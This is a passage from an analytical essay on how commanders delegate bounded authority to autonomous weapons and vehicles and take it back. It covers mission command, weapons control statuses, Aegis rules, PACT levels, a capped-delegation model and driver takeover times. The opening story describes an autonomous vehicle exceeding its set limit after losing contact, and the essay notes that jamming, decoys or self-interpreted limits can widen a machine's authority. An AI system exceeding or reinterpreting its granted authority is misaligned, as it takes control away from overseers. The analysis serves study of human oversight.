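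On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to message the commander, but the message fails because it has entered a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

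A human driver who did the same would be following Army doctrine closely, and the wounded soldier would probably want the driver to keep going. The precedent is troubling for weapons, though, because if a machine may exceed its limits whenever it loses contact, an enemy can expand the machine's authority by jamming its communications. Even the 5% limit needs interpretation, because it is unclear from the order whether time lost to dust counts towards it.

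Hepworth and colleagues use the story, along with recent advances in AI, to revise Bunker's verdicts.

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not assessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
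| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The two sides differ largely because they apply different standards for meeting a principle. Bunker asks whether a machine can understand a moral situation as a person does. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether it has a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints, and they agree that its understanding falls short of a person's. They also concede that the vehicle cannot trust anyone, but argue that one-way trust may be enough for a task like this if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

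The story is weak evidence for the four changed verdicts, since its writers decided that the vehicle would succeed. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet measured, formalised or even defined a machine's understanding, which is hard to reconcile with a "yes" for shared understanding. Their assessment omits competence because it covers only the principles that appear most often in six sets of Western doctrine, and only the Australian and American lists include competence. Yet the rescue depends on competence throughout, and in the story the army had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle months earlier.

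### Duty, punishment and refusal

Bunker also objects that machines do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. A lieutenant who abandons the bridge out of fear has failed in her duty, and she knows that a court martial may follow. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* makes the related legal objection that a court can convict and punish a fallible commander but not a fallible robot.

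A robot may not need either duty or fear of punishment. These help keep soldiers at the bridge when they want to run, and a robot has no such wish. If it makes a mistake, engineers may be able to correct every copy of its software, whereas a court martial can't correct every soldier. But punishment also serves victims and the public. The article's argument is based on the principle that courts must be able to restrain the state's use of power, and software updates don't satisfy that principle.

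The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible. Hepworth and colleagues add that a military unit already has rules and controls that make it accountable as a whole. These arguments work reasonably well for professional accountability but leave a gap in criminal law, where the Australian rules described earlier require knowledge or recklessness by the commander. A court can convict a lieutenant who deliberately fires on the villagers, but if a well-tested robot fires on them in a way nobody foresaw, there may be nobody to convict, even if the commander loses his job.

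People can also refuse orders. A soldier has a duty to disobey an order to shoot prisoners, and an officer who wants a massacre needs many others to go along with it, but may need very few if robots do the shooting. Designers can build in refusals, such as a rule against firing at anyone who is surrendering, and a robot might follow that rule more reliably than a frightened or vengeful soldier would. But such rules cover only the abuses that designers anticipated, and whoever controls the software can remove them. A robot with wider discretion to judge its orders might refuse more abusive orders, but it might also refuse lawful ones.

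The most practical answer to these objections is to give machines only the tasks on which they have proved reliable. In The Forge's *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance* (2019), Mark McCallum points out that armed forces don't trust people blindly either. They set recruiting standards, require qualifications and retest aircrew regularly. He proposes military aviation as a model for governing autonomous machines. A machine that keeps learning may change after it passes its test, so he would have officials approve its training data and might require it to requalify. He doubts that this will be enough for everyone, because people whose lives or careers are at stake may still prefer a human comrade.

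Testers can cover only the situations they think of, whereas mission command exists largely for situations nobody thought of. Narrowing the task makes the tests more convincing, but it also reduces the need for mission command. The destroyer's gun has a narrow job and needs no understanding of the captain's intent, while the rescue vehicle needs some understanding of what its commander wants. Robots holding the bridge would need most of what the lieutenant knows, and they would be the hardest of the three to test.

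### How networks could end mission command among people

Machines may also change how commanders treat their human subordinates. Once every headquarters can see the same live picture of a battle, a general or a minister can direct a squad on another continent. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, compare this to a coach becoming a chess player who moves the pieces himself. They expect senior leaders to be tempted to micromanage and bypass their staffs. They also worry that political leaders may start preventive wars because the technology makes such wars look easy.

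Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, think automation will move the human decisions that matter up to higher headquarters. They expect it to reach the smallest units first, where robots will coordinate with one another at machine speed. To improve on what the robots are doing, a lieutenant would have to process information faster than they can, then pass on a correction without disrupting them, which Hill and Niemi consider highly unlikely. They see a precedent for this centralized control in the Macedonian phalanx, which could not work if the units inside it made independent decisions.

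If they are right, meaningful human command could leave fewer humans in the chain of command. A colonel who gives a swarm of robots a purpose and limits is practising a form of mission command, but without the captains and lieutenants who used to interpret the colonel's intent. Hepworth and colleagues even envisage a machine that divides its mission into parts and delegates them to other machines. Replacing human subordinates with machines would also remove many of the people who might have refused an unlawful order.

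Past technology gives only limited support to the prediction. Radio made it easier to direct distant units, but the German army between the world wars adopted it while still delegating decisions to junior leaders. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a forecast from the 1990s that mission command would die with "the last non-digital company command". The article also reports that observers credited mission command with the Ukrainian army's tactical superiority early in the Russian invasion, well into the digital age. The observers offered this as an explanation and did not measure the effect, but the case suggests that networks need not end mission command.

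Mission command also faces threats other than networks. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Townsend of the US Army said that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere". War Room, an Army War College publication, describes a lack of trust and an aversion to risk that bureaucracy encourages. A live video feed makes it easier for an officer who already dislikes delegating to keep control.

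### Varying the style of command

Hill and Niemi are less troubled by centralisation because they don't think delegation should be the default. They argue that good judgment is rare and that most officers "muddle through". General Custer was exercising mission command when he led his men to disaster at the Little Bighorn. Hill and Niemi propose "flexive command", under which whoever can make the best choice in time makes it, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

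Who should make a decision depends on how quickly it must be made, how complex the problem is, how difficult it is to communicate, and the political and strategic consequences of failure. The rescue vehicle is a good candidate for delegation because it has a poor radio link and must deal with obstacles that nobody at headquarters can see. A ship enforcing the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis was a poor candidate, because a local mistake could have led to nuclear war. Complexity can also be a reason to make a decision at a higher level. The crew of Apollo 13 needed the engineers on the ground to work out how to improvise an air filter.

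Two years after Hill and Niemi's article, the US Army revised its doctrine in ways that narrow the disagreement. It stopped using "mission command" as a name for command and control in general, conceding that the older usage had caused confusion. The revised doctrine also calls for tighter control in operations that need close timing, such as landing troops by helicopter, and looser control in a pursuit.

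Flexive command is less helpful when the answers to its questions conflict, and Hill and Niemi admit that it offers few simple prescriptions. When an apparent missile is two miles from a destroyer, the need for speed favours leaving the decision to the gun, but the object might be a friendly aircraft, which favours leaving it to the captain or someone more senior.

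## How the limits of a machine's authority are set

A captain who leaves that decision to the gun can still set limits beforehand, such as what the gun may shoot at, how close the object must be, and when the gun's authority ends. This bounded grant of authority may be a written order, a set of rules in a computer or a few choices on a screen. Because a gun can't fill gaps in the grant with common sense, as a lieutenant can, the captain has to think of more cases in advance.

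### A complete grant

A complete grant of authority specifies the task, the class of target, the area, the duration, the amount of force, the conditions that end the authority, and the cases the machine must refer to a person. For example, a grant might apply to a destroyer's gun while the ship escorts a tanker through a strait.

| Item | The captain's order |
|---|---|
| Task | Destroy missiles that are about to hit this ship |
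| Targets | Anything flying faster than 700 km/h, below 300 metres, on a course that passes within 100 metres of the ship, and not sending a friendly identification signal |
| Area | Within one mile of the ship, except the arc where the tanker is |
| Duration | From 0600 until the ship leaves the strait, and no later than 1000 |
| Force | Up to 200 rounds at one object and 1,000 in all |
| Ending conditions | The gun goes back to waiting for approval if the identification receiver fails, the ship launches its helicopter, or the tanker leaves its arc |
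| Referral | Ask the captain about any slower object heading for the ship |

The speed threshold depends on how much time the crew would have to decide. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than four minutes to cover eight miles, which is enough time to ask the captain. A cruise missile covers the same distance in about 42 seconds, and the radar may not detect it at that range. The captain therefore delegates decisions about fast objects to the machine and keeps authority over slow ones.

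The gun's computer can only infer whether an object is a missile about to hit the ship, by testing the object's speed, height, course and signal. The inference is usually right, but a friendly jet flying low towards the ship with a broken transmitter would meet every condition, and the gun would fire at it. Schraagen acknowledges in *Bounded Autonomy* that last-resort guns of this kind also destroy friendly targets that match their preset criteria.

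The limits in the other rows have drawbacks too. Keeping the gun out of the tanker's arc protects the tanker from stray shells, but prevents the gun from firing at a missile that comes from behind the tanker. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun fires 200 rounds in under three seconds. The limit on total rounds allows five such bursts before the crew must approve every shot, which might be too few in a heavy attack.

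### Weapons free, tight and hold

In air defence, a short order called a weapons control status sets part of a unit's authority to fire. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give a version for weapons used against small drones. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at drones it recognises as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any drone it has not positively recognised as friendly.

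| Status | Recognised as hostile | Unidentified | Recognised as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Only in self-defence or on orders | Only in self-defence or on orders | Do not fire |
| Tight | May fire | Do not fire, except in self-defence | Do not fire |
| Free | May fire | May fire | Do not fire |

The main difference between tight and free is what happens to an object nobody has identified, so the method of identification matters as much as the status itself. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, names positive identification as the preferred method. This relies on the drone's own features, such as its appearance or an electronic signal. Units usually combine it with procedural identification, which relies on the drone's position, height and heading at a given time. Both sides may fly the same model, so even a perfect view of a drone may not show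 whose it is.

The weapons control status reaches soldiers through a series of orders. A battalion copies it from the brigade's order into its own plan, adds the criteria for engaging drones, and passes both to its companies, which rehearse them. The status doesn't determine how to engage. A unit might have nets, lasers and machine guns, and "weapons free" doesn't specify which to use over a town.

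The self-defence exception is harder to give to a machine than to a soldier. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, all weapons control procedures preserve the right of self-defence, but whether that right extends to defending others depends on more detailed instructions. Someone would therefore have to specify whether the exception allows the destroyer's gun to fire at a missile aimed at the tanker.

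Those detailed instructions can themselves cause problems. In December 2025, the American government replaced about ten memoranda on drones over its domestic bases with one, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The department judged the old ones outdated and wanted commanders to use their authority without ambiguity. A base commander who has to read ten documents to find the limits of that authority may well do nothing, and a programmer who overlooks one of them may give a machine too much authority.

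A clear status does not prevent every accident. The US Navy uses "weapons postures", orders that set how ready each weapon should be to fire. It introduced them after the carrier USS Saratoga accidentally hit a Turkish destroyer with missiles in 1992. *Weapon Systems Postures*, a Navy training slide, reports more than 15 major weapons accidents and incidents since then. It gives no earlier rate for comparison, so the postures may still have reduced accidents.

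### Stored rules on Aegis ships

The limits can be set in much more detail on Aegis, the combat system that directs the radar and missiles on American destroyers. Its operators write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about objects on the radar. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a rule can refer to an object's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and reply to an identification signal, as well as how close it will pass and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

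Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings for firing:

- On manual, the crew carry out every engagement themselves.
- On Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, the calculation needed to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire.
- On Auto SM, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- On Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that meets its parameters unless the crew stop it.

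Despite the names, only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. A crew can also use different settings for different threats at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre that a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts a ship's rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and that the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew disable the weapons and activate the rules to see whether anything nearby would trigger them. This is safe because no weapon can fire until somebody turns the key on the Fire Inhibit Switch. Only the captain may activate the rules, unless he delegates that power in writing to the officer on watch. By contrast, crews of the Army's Patriot missile system in 2003 chose from a handful of modes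 whose rules designers had written years earlier.

Galluch preferred manual control against one or two missiles. But a watch has only 10 or 12 people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats, so they could miss something. The ship therefore keeps a separate package of rules for attacks that would overwhelm the watch, and the captain can activate it with one button.

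In a simulator, Scharre watched Galluch's team fire in under a minute in manual mode. Semi-Auto mode cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special mode, the missiles launched within a few seconds of an officer turning the key. But the crew kept the key off until the target appeared and turned it off again immediately after the shot.

Scharre thinks this caution helps explain why the Navy has run Aegis with so few accidents. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, thinks the same caution could lose a ship. *Trust in the Machine* opens with a fictional missile attack near a Chinese-held reef, in which a destroyer has less than five seconds to respond and its key is off. Galluch's crew could activate tested rules in seconds, but five seconds is very little time to recognise an attack, give the order and turn a key. Against missiles like these, the captain has to choose the setting before entering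 the area, guessing whether anyone will shoot.

Montgomery also interviewed operators, who lacked confidence in the automatic setting partly because they didn't understand how the rules interact. Their worry is reasonable. If one rule forbids firing towards the tanker and another permits firing at any fast, low object, someone must decide which takes priority. Thirty rules make 435 pairs to check, and even more groups of three. Galluch said his crew tested how their rules overlapped, but a crew can test only against the traffic and weather it meets or thinks to simulate.

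### Authority contracts in the cockpit

A fighter pilot flying alone may want the computer to release flares by itself but never to choose a target. Around 2000, British defence researchers working on an experimental "Cognitive Cockpit" devised PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) to set such limits. The pilot makes a contract with the computer about each task by assigning the task one of six levels of computer authority.

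| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing on its own | Keeps full authority |
| At call | Advise when asked | Asks, then decides |
| Advisory | Offer advice | Accepts or ignores it |
| In support | Offer advice, and act on it if authorised | Authorises the action |
| Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes it if necessary |
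| Automatic | Act with full authority | Can interrupt |

Before take-off, a pilot might set flares to "direct support", route changes to "in support", and weapons release to "commanded". The pilot can change these levels in flight, or agree before take-off to rules that change them automatically. For example, flares could move to "automatic" whenever a sensor detects an approaching missile, because the pilot is then too busy to grant the computer that authority.

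PACT gives each task its own level, so the Defense Science Board's complaint that one level cannot describe a whole vehicle largely doesn't apply to it. But a PACT level only divides authority between pilot and computer, so the contract must also limit how many flares the computer may release and where.

### Calling a play

In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue that supervisors can rarely adjust what they delegate to automation as flexibly as they would with another person. They propose that people delegate to machines in a similar way to a football coach delegating to players. The coach calls a play the team has practised, perhaps with one change, and the players work out the rest.

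Suppose an officer supervises four drones and calls a play named "inspect bridge". The officer assigns two drones, sets a minimum height of 100 metres, orders them back by 1400 and forbids them to cross the river. The computer plans the route and decides which drone photographs which side. If the officer cares about the route, he can draw it himself. Leaving more decisions to the computer saves him work, but he then knows less about what the drones will do.

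In 2007, Perceptronics Solutions stressed that operators using a delegation interface choose when to hand tasks over, so they control any change in how work is divided. It also noted that little experimental research existed on people supervising unmanned vehicles. The best-known tests of the playbook idea used RoboFlag, a computer game of capture the flag between two teams of robots.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three RoboFlag experiments. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots against the same number of opponents. Depending on the condition, participants could call automated plays, set waypoints for the robots, or do both. In the second experiment, they performed better when they could mix plays and waypoints, although their workload rose slightly. The third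 compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed the commands were and whether a command went to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

Flexibility probably stops helping when a person has no time to use it. An officer with eight drones and a minute to spare may do better with a few fixed plays than with many options. The experiments are only indirect evidence about limits, because they measured game performance and workload. They did not measure whether players set sensible boundaries or noticed when a play was about to do something they hadn't intended.

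### Directives written in advance

In Devitt's "advance control directives", commanders authorise before an operation what a machine may do in circumstances they describe. The directives are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients decide which treatments to accept if they later become unable to choose. They are meant for operations that move too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that nobody could concentrate throughout. Commanders have time beforehand to deliberate and take advice, and this deliberation is supposed to make them morally and legally responsible for what follows.

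Most arguments about automation concern speed, so slow operations are easy to overlook. *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School project on unmanned vessels, aims to keep undersea vehicles compliant with their commander's intent for as long as they exist, even though long distances and long periods on station limit their operators' control. A directive for such a vehicle might have to anticipate a ceasefire.

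The medical comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient mostly accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander imposes risks on other people. A doctor also reads the patient's directive and can notice that it predates a new treatment, or that the patient obviously didn't mean it to cover a bee sting, but no one makes that check when a weapon follows its directive.

Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, uses the term "bounded autonomy" by analogy with the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people choose sensibly within a simplified picture of the world because the real one is too complicated. Machines also depend on a simplified picture, and their autonomy lasts only while that picture is good enough. Schraagen separates platform autonomy, a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets by itself, from mission autonomy, which concerns what the weapon should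 do and within which constraints. People decide those tasks and constraints, and there are often hundreds of them involved, from designers and testers to the staff who plan a strike.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something in a programmed class, such as an enemy radar, and then dives into it. Schraagen reasons that even this weapon remains under human control, because people programmed the class and switched the weapon on. But by that standard a sea mine is under human control too, since somebody set its trigger before dropping it in the water. Setting the parameters shows that people made a choice, but their control over the result depends on how well they could predict what would meet those parameters. This is much easier to predict for a gun covering one mile for four hours than for a munition searching a province.

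### How tight a limit should be

Economists model this problem as a boss delegating a decision to a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. The boss can't pay for good decisions and can only restrict the subordinate's options. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in the late 1970s, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek (2008) worked out the best restrictions under more general conditions.

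Suppose a captain lets a machine decide how much force to use against an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount, x, is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. If the machine uses an amount a, the loss is the squared error, (a − x)². The machine can determine x, but it aims for x + b, perhaps because its designers worried more about missed missiles than about wasted ammunition.

If the captain doesn't delegate, he must choose one amount without seeing x. His best choice is the middle, 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. If he delegates without a limit, the machine always overshoots by b, so the loss is b², or 0.01 when b = 0.1.

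Now suppose he sets a cap, c. When x is below c − b, the cap has no effect and the loss is still b². When x is above c − b, the machine uses exactly c and the loss is (c − x)². The expected loss is the sum of the two parts:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − x)² dx, with x running from c − b to 1

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The slope of this curve is b² − (1 − c)². It equals zero when 1 − c = b, so the best cap is c = 1 − b. Putting that back into the formula gives:

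L = b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

With b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and the expected loss is about 0.0087. The cap takes effect only when the right amount is between 0.8 and 1. It then replaces the machine's inflated answers with 0.9, which is a good guess because it is the average right amount in that range.

| Arrangement | Expected loss, b = 0.1 | Expected loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
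| Delegation without a cap | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Delegation with a cap at 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

Letting the mildly biased machine use what it knows provides nearly all the benefit, and the cap removes only about 13% of the remaining loss. When b = 0.3, delegating with a cap is the best option, and delegating without one is worse than not delegating. Once b reaches 0.5, the captain may as well choose the middle himself.

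The model assumes that the captain knows b. A cap can still help if he misjudges the size of b. If he sets the cap at 0.9 and b turns out to be 0.3, the loss is 0.0633, well below 0.0900. But the cap is worthless if he gets the direction of b wrong, because a machine that always aims too low never reaches it. Tests can reveal a bias, but the bias may be different in battle.

It also assumes that the captain knows the range of situations. If an attack requires 1.5 on a scale he thought ended at 1, the uncapped machine still overshoots by 0.1 and loses 0.01, while the capped machine loses 0.36. Safety engineers make the same kind of mistake with walls. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had 30-foot flood walls. In 2011, tsunami waves of more than 40 feet went over them and knocked out 12 of the plant's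 13 backup generators.

The model assumes that the machine sees the situation correctly, which an enemy will try to prevent. If a decoy makes a situation that calls for a response of 0 look like one that calls for 1, the cap reduces the loss from 1.21 to 0.81, but the machine still uses nearly its full force when none was needed. The U.S. Army's drone manual advises soldiers to build decoys that are recognisable in the same ways as the real target, "only more so". An enemy who knows a grant's target criteria can build decoys to match them. A limit meant to contain deception would have to be much lower than one meant to correct a bias, and would do more harm in a real attack.

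### How limits fail

A machine can follow a limit as written and still defeat its purpose. The captain's permission for the gun to fire on its own ends when the ship launches its helicopter, because he wants to protect friendly aircrew, but a jet from a nearby carrier doesn't end it. The target criteria can also be too narrow. A missile approaching at 690 kilometres an hour is below the speed threshold, so the gun needs the captain's approval to fire. If the radar first detects the missile at two miles, he has about 17 seconds before it hits.

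The captain could add a rule for each of these cases, but each new rule creates more interactions to check. He could instead give the purpose to an AI program that reads plain language and let it decide whether a case fits. This might save the jet, but it would also let the program interpret the limits of its own authority, and the crew would find its decisions harder to predict than those based on a speed threshold. One compromise is to let the program use the purpose only to hold fire or ask, and never to fire at something the written criteria exclude. This is still risky, because holding fire can be fatal when the ship is under attack.

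A flaw in a grant of authority becomes more dangerous when many machines are given the same grant. CNAS argues that people tend to make different mistakes in the same situation, while a fleet of identical weapons may all make the same mistake at once. Letting each Aegis captain tailor the rules to the ship's mission should reduce this danger somewhat, but it also means more rules that could be wrong.

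A series of permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. For example, the robots holding the bridge might be forbidden to trap civilians, but each allowed to close a road for up to an hour if it sees armed men. If four roads lead out of the village and four robots each see armed men and close a different one, the villagers cannot leave as the fighting approaches. The robots could keep the roads closed for nearly the whole day without breaking the one-hour limit by opening them for a minute each hour.

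The commander could require at least one road to remain open at all times. To follow that rule, each robot needs information about what the others are doing, which it can't get if the enemy is jamming their radios. The commander could instead pick one road before the operation and forbid any robot to close it, a cruder rule that works without radios.

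## How people take authority back from a machine

Even a careful grant of authority will sometimes be wrong, and then somebody has to take it back. A sailor can press a hold-fire button, a driver can grab the wheel, or a permission can expire at a set time. These methods differ in who has to act first and in what the machine does if nobody acts.

### Five routes back

| Route | Who starts it | What the person must know | If nobody answers |
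|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The supervisor | What the machine is about to do, and how long is left | The machine acts |
| Manual override | The person taking over | How to take control, and what state the task is in | The machine carries on |
| Expiring permission | A clock, or a condition people set earlier | When the permission ends and whether to renew it | The machine loses the authority |
| Requested handover | The machine | Why the machine is asking, and when it will let go | A fallback, such as stopping |
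| Lost-link response | The machine, when the signal fails | What plan the machine will follow without a signal | The machine follows that plan |

A person can veto a single action or override the machine and take over the whole task. A driver who overrides a car must start steering it immediately, whereas a sailor who vetoes a shot doesn't have to aim the gun. In both cases, the machine keeps its authority until somebody notices a problem.

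An expiring permission ends even if the commander has forgotten about the machine or can no longer reach it. But it can also expire while it is still needed. At 1000, the gun guarding the destroyer in the strait goes back to requiring approval, even if a missile is a mile away. The captain could let the permission extend automatically during an attack, but then data from the gun's own radar would help determine how long the gun's authority lasts.

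When a machine requests a handover, it has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for a person to respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which drivers may sleep. When the car needs a driver, it raises the seat and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounds every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, and if nobody takes over, the car stops. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars gave far less notice, requesting a takeover only about half a second before leaving their lane, so their drivers had to spot the trouble themselves.

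Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish between a backup remote ship operator, who decides when to step in, and a passive one, who waits for the ship to request help. The passive job is less demanding, but it depends entirely on the ship detecting that something is wrong. The review finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

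A drone that loses its radio link might circle, fly home or continue its mission, depending on the plan its crew loaded. An enemy can trigger that plan by jamming the link. If the drone flies home, jamming is an easy defence against it. If it continues an attack, jamming stops the operator from calling it off. As a compromise, the drone can be allowed to keep flying and watching but not to fire, although the enemy can then still prevent a strike by jamming.

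### Who changes the division of work

Automation is adaptable when the person changes how much the machine does, and adaptive when the system makes that change. The PACT contracts between a fighter pilot and the cockpit computer allowed both.

Adaptive automation can help people who are too busy to ask for help, which is often when they need it most, or who can't ask, such as an unconscious pilot. But the system may misjudge what they need. With adaptable automation, people make the changes themselves, so they usually know about them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that a driver's physical readiness and gaze are well-tested predictors of takeover time. They consider signals such as heart rate promising but less reliable, so a car that kept control because its driver's pulse suggested stress would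 be acting on fairly weak evidence.

People can lose track of which mode is active. In cars with driver assistance, braking commonly switches off the automatic speed control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only temporarily override it, depending on the car. A driver used to the temporary override might press the accelerator in an unfamiliar car, release it, and expect the car to resume keeping its distance. If the system has switched off, neither the driver nor the system is controlling that distance.

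Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, advise designers to make signals easy to tell apart and to let users detect events at the pace of their work. Adaptive automation makes this harder because it adds mode changes that the display has to show, often when other alarms are sounding. It helps to let people approve the rules for automatic changes beforehand, but they still have to remember the rules.

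### How long drivers take

The best measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers at 70 miles an hour on a simulated motorway. A recorded voice and a dashboard symbol signalled them to resume control in ordinary traffic, with no emergency. The median time was 4.46 seconds when drivers had no other task and 6.06 seconds when they were reading *National Geographic*, according to *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson's thesis. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.06 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7. The drivers had instructions to take over only when they felt safe, so some of the slowest times may reflect caution rather than inability.

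*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. This mean is much lower than Eriksson and Stanton's medians, probably because many of the studies used emergencies. Drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when experimenters gave them more time than when they had a short deadline. They might use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their posture before touching the wheel. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.

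Drivers also took over about one second faster on their second attempt. This matters because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and Eriksson and Stanton's drivers were asked to change modes every 30 to 45 seconds. Someone on a real road might go weeks without such a request. But a simulator can't hurt anyone, so drivers may hurry less than they would in traffic. Simulator studies are therefore better evidence of what slows people down than of how many seconds a real driver needs.

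Later studies have looked at more realistic distractions and at real roads. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), written for the British Department for Transport, analysed 87 people in two simulators. They watched films, played Tetris, did puzzles, or moved cotton balls from a packet to a cup under the chin to imitate eating popcorn. The rules for the first approved self-driving system allow 10 seconds for a takeover. The participants didn't know about this limit. Some exceeded it, and even putting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay.

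Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that require the driver to watch throughout. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system disengaged. The median gap across all of these takeovers was 0.08 seconds. Most experiments measure takeover time from a request by the car. Real drivers often take over without a request, so researchers can't measure their takeover time in the same way.

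### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

Suppose a car gives its driver 10 seconds to take over. In one group of 100 drivers, everybody takes six seconds. In another group of 100, 95 drivers take three seconds and five take 20. The second group has the lower mean, 3.85 seconds, but five of its drivers don't take over in time.

Small failure rates also add up. If drivers fail to answer 1% of requests in time, a driver who receives one request on each of 250 working days has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of at least one failure in the year. This assumes failures are independent, but in practice they probably cluster among tired or distracted drivers, whose risk is therefore higher than the overall rate.

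In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that studies with longer mean takeover times also had more widely spread times (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean is some guide to the slowest responses. But the studies' averages excluded people who never responded, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose not to recommend a safe time limit. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to accommodate the full range of drivers. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a seven-second limit borrowed from emergency studies could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic.

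Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended limits left an average buffer of six seconds beyond that. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment on limits of this kind, in which each driver did a memory task and took control nine times. The idea is sensible, but a limit based on the driver's average time would still be too short for slower takeovers unless the buffer covered them. Designers can't solve this by always asking very early, because a driver who sees no reason for the request may treat it as a false alarm.

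### Resuming control without understanding

A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing much about what is happening. In the Department for Transport study, people rarely checked their mirrors after being asked to take over. Some started driving while still holding a pen or with a film playing. Phone users often took over quickly because they hadn't properly stopped what they were doing, so their fast times made them look better prepared than they were.

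Drivers taking back control of the car needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering in Merat, Jamson and Lai's *Transition to manual* (2014), according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*. The study compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered by how long drivers had looked away from the road.

The risk of a collision can also keep rising after a person intervenes. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their speeds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Brakes take time to work, so this does not necessarily mean the drivers made things worse.

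Pilots can have the same trouble as drivers, despite having more training. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and one of the pilots promptly announced that he had control. Eriksson's thesis points out that nothing on the display linked the disconnection to the sensors, and one message could have led the pilots to think the aircraft was flying too fast. The pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The pilots had time to recover but didn't understand what was wrong, and the aircraft fell into the sea more than four minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people aboard.

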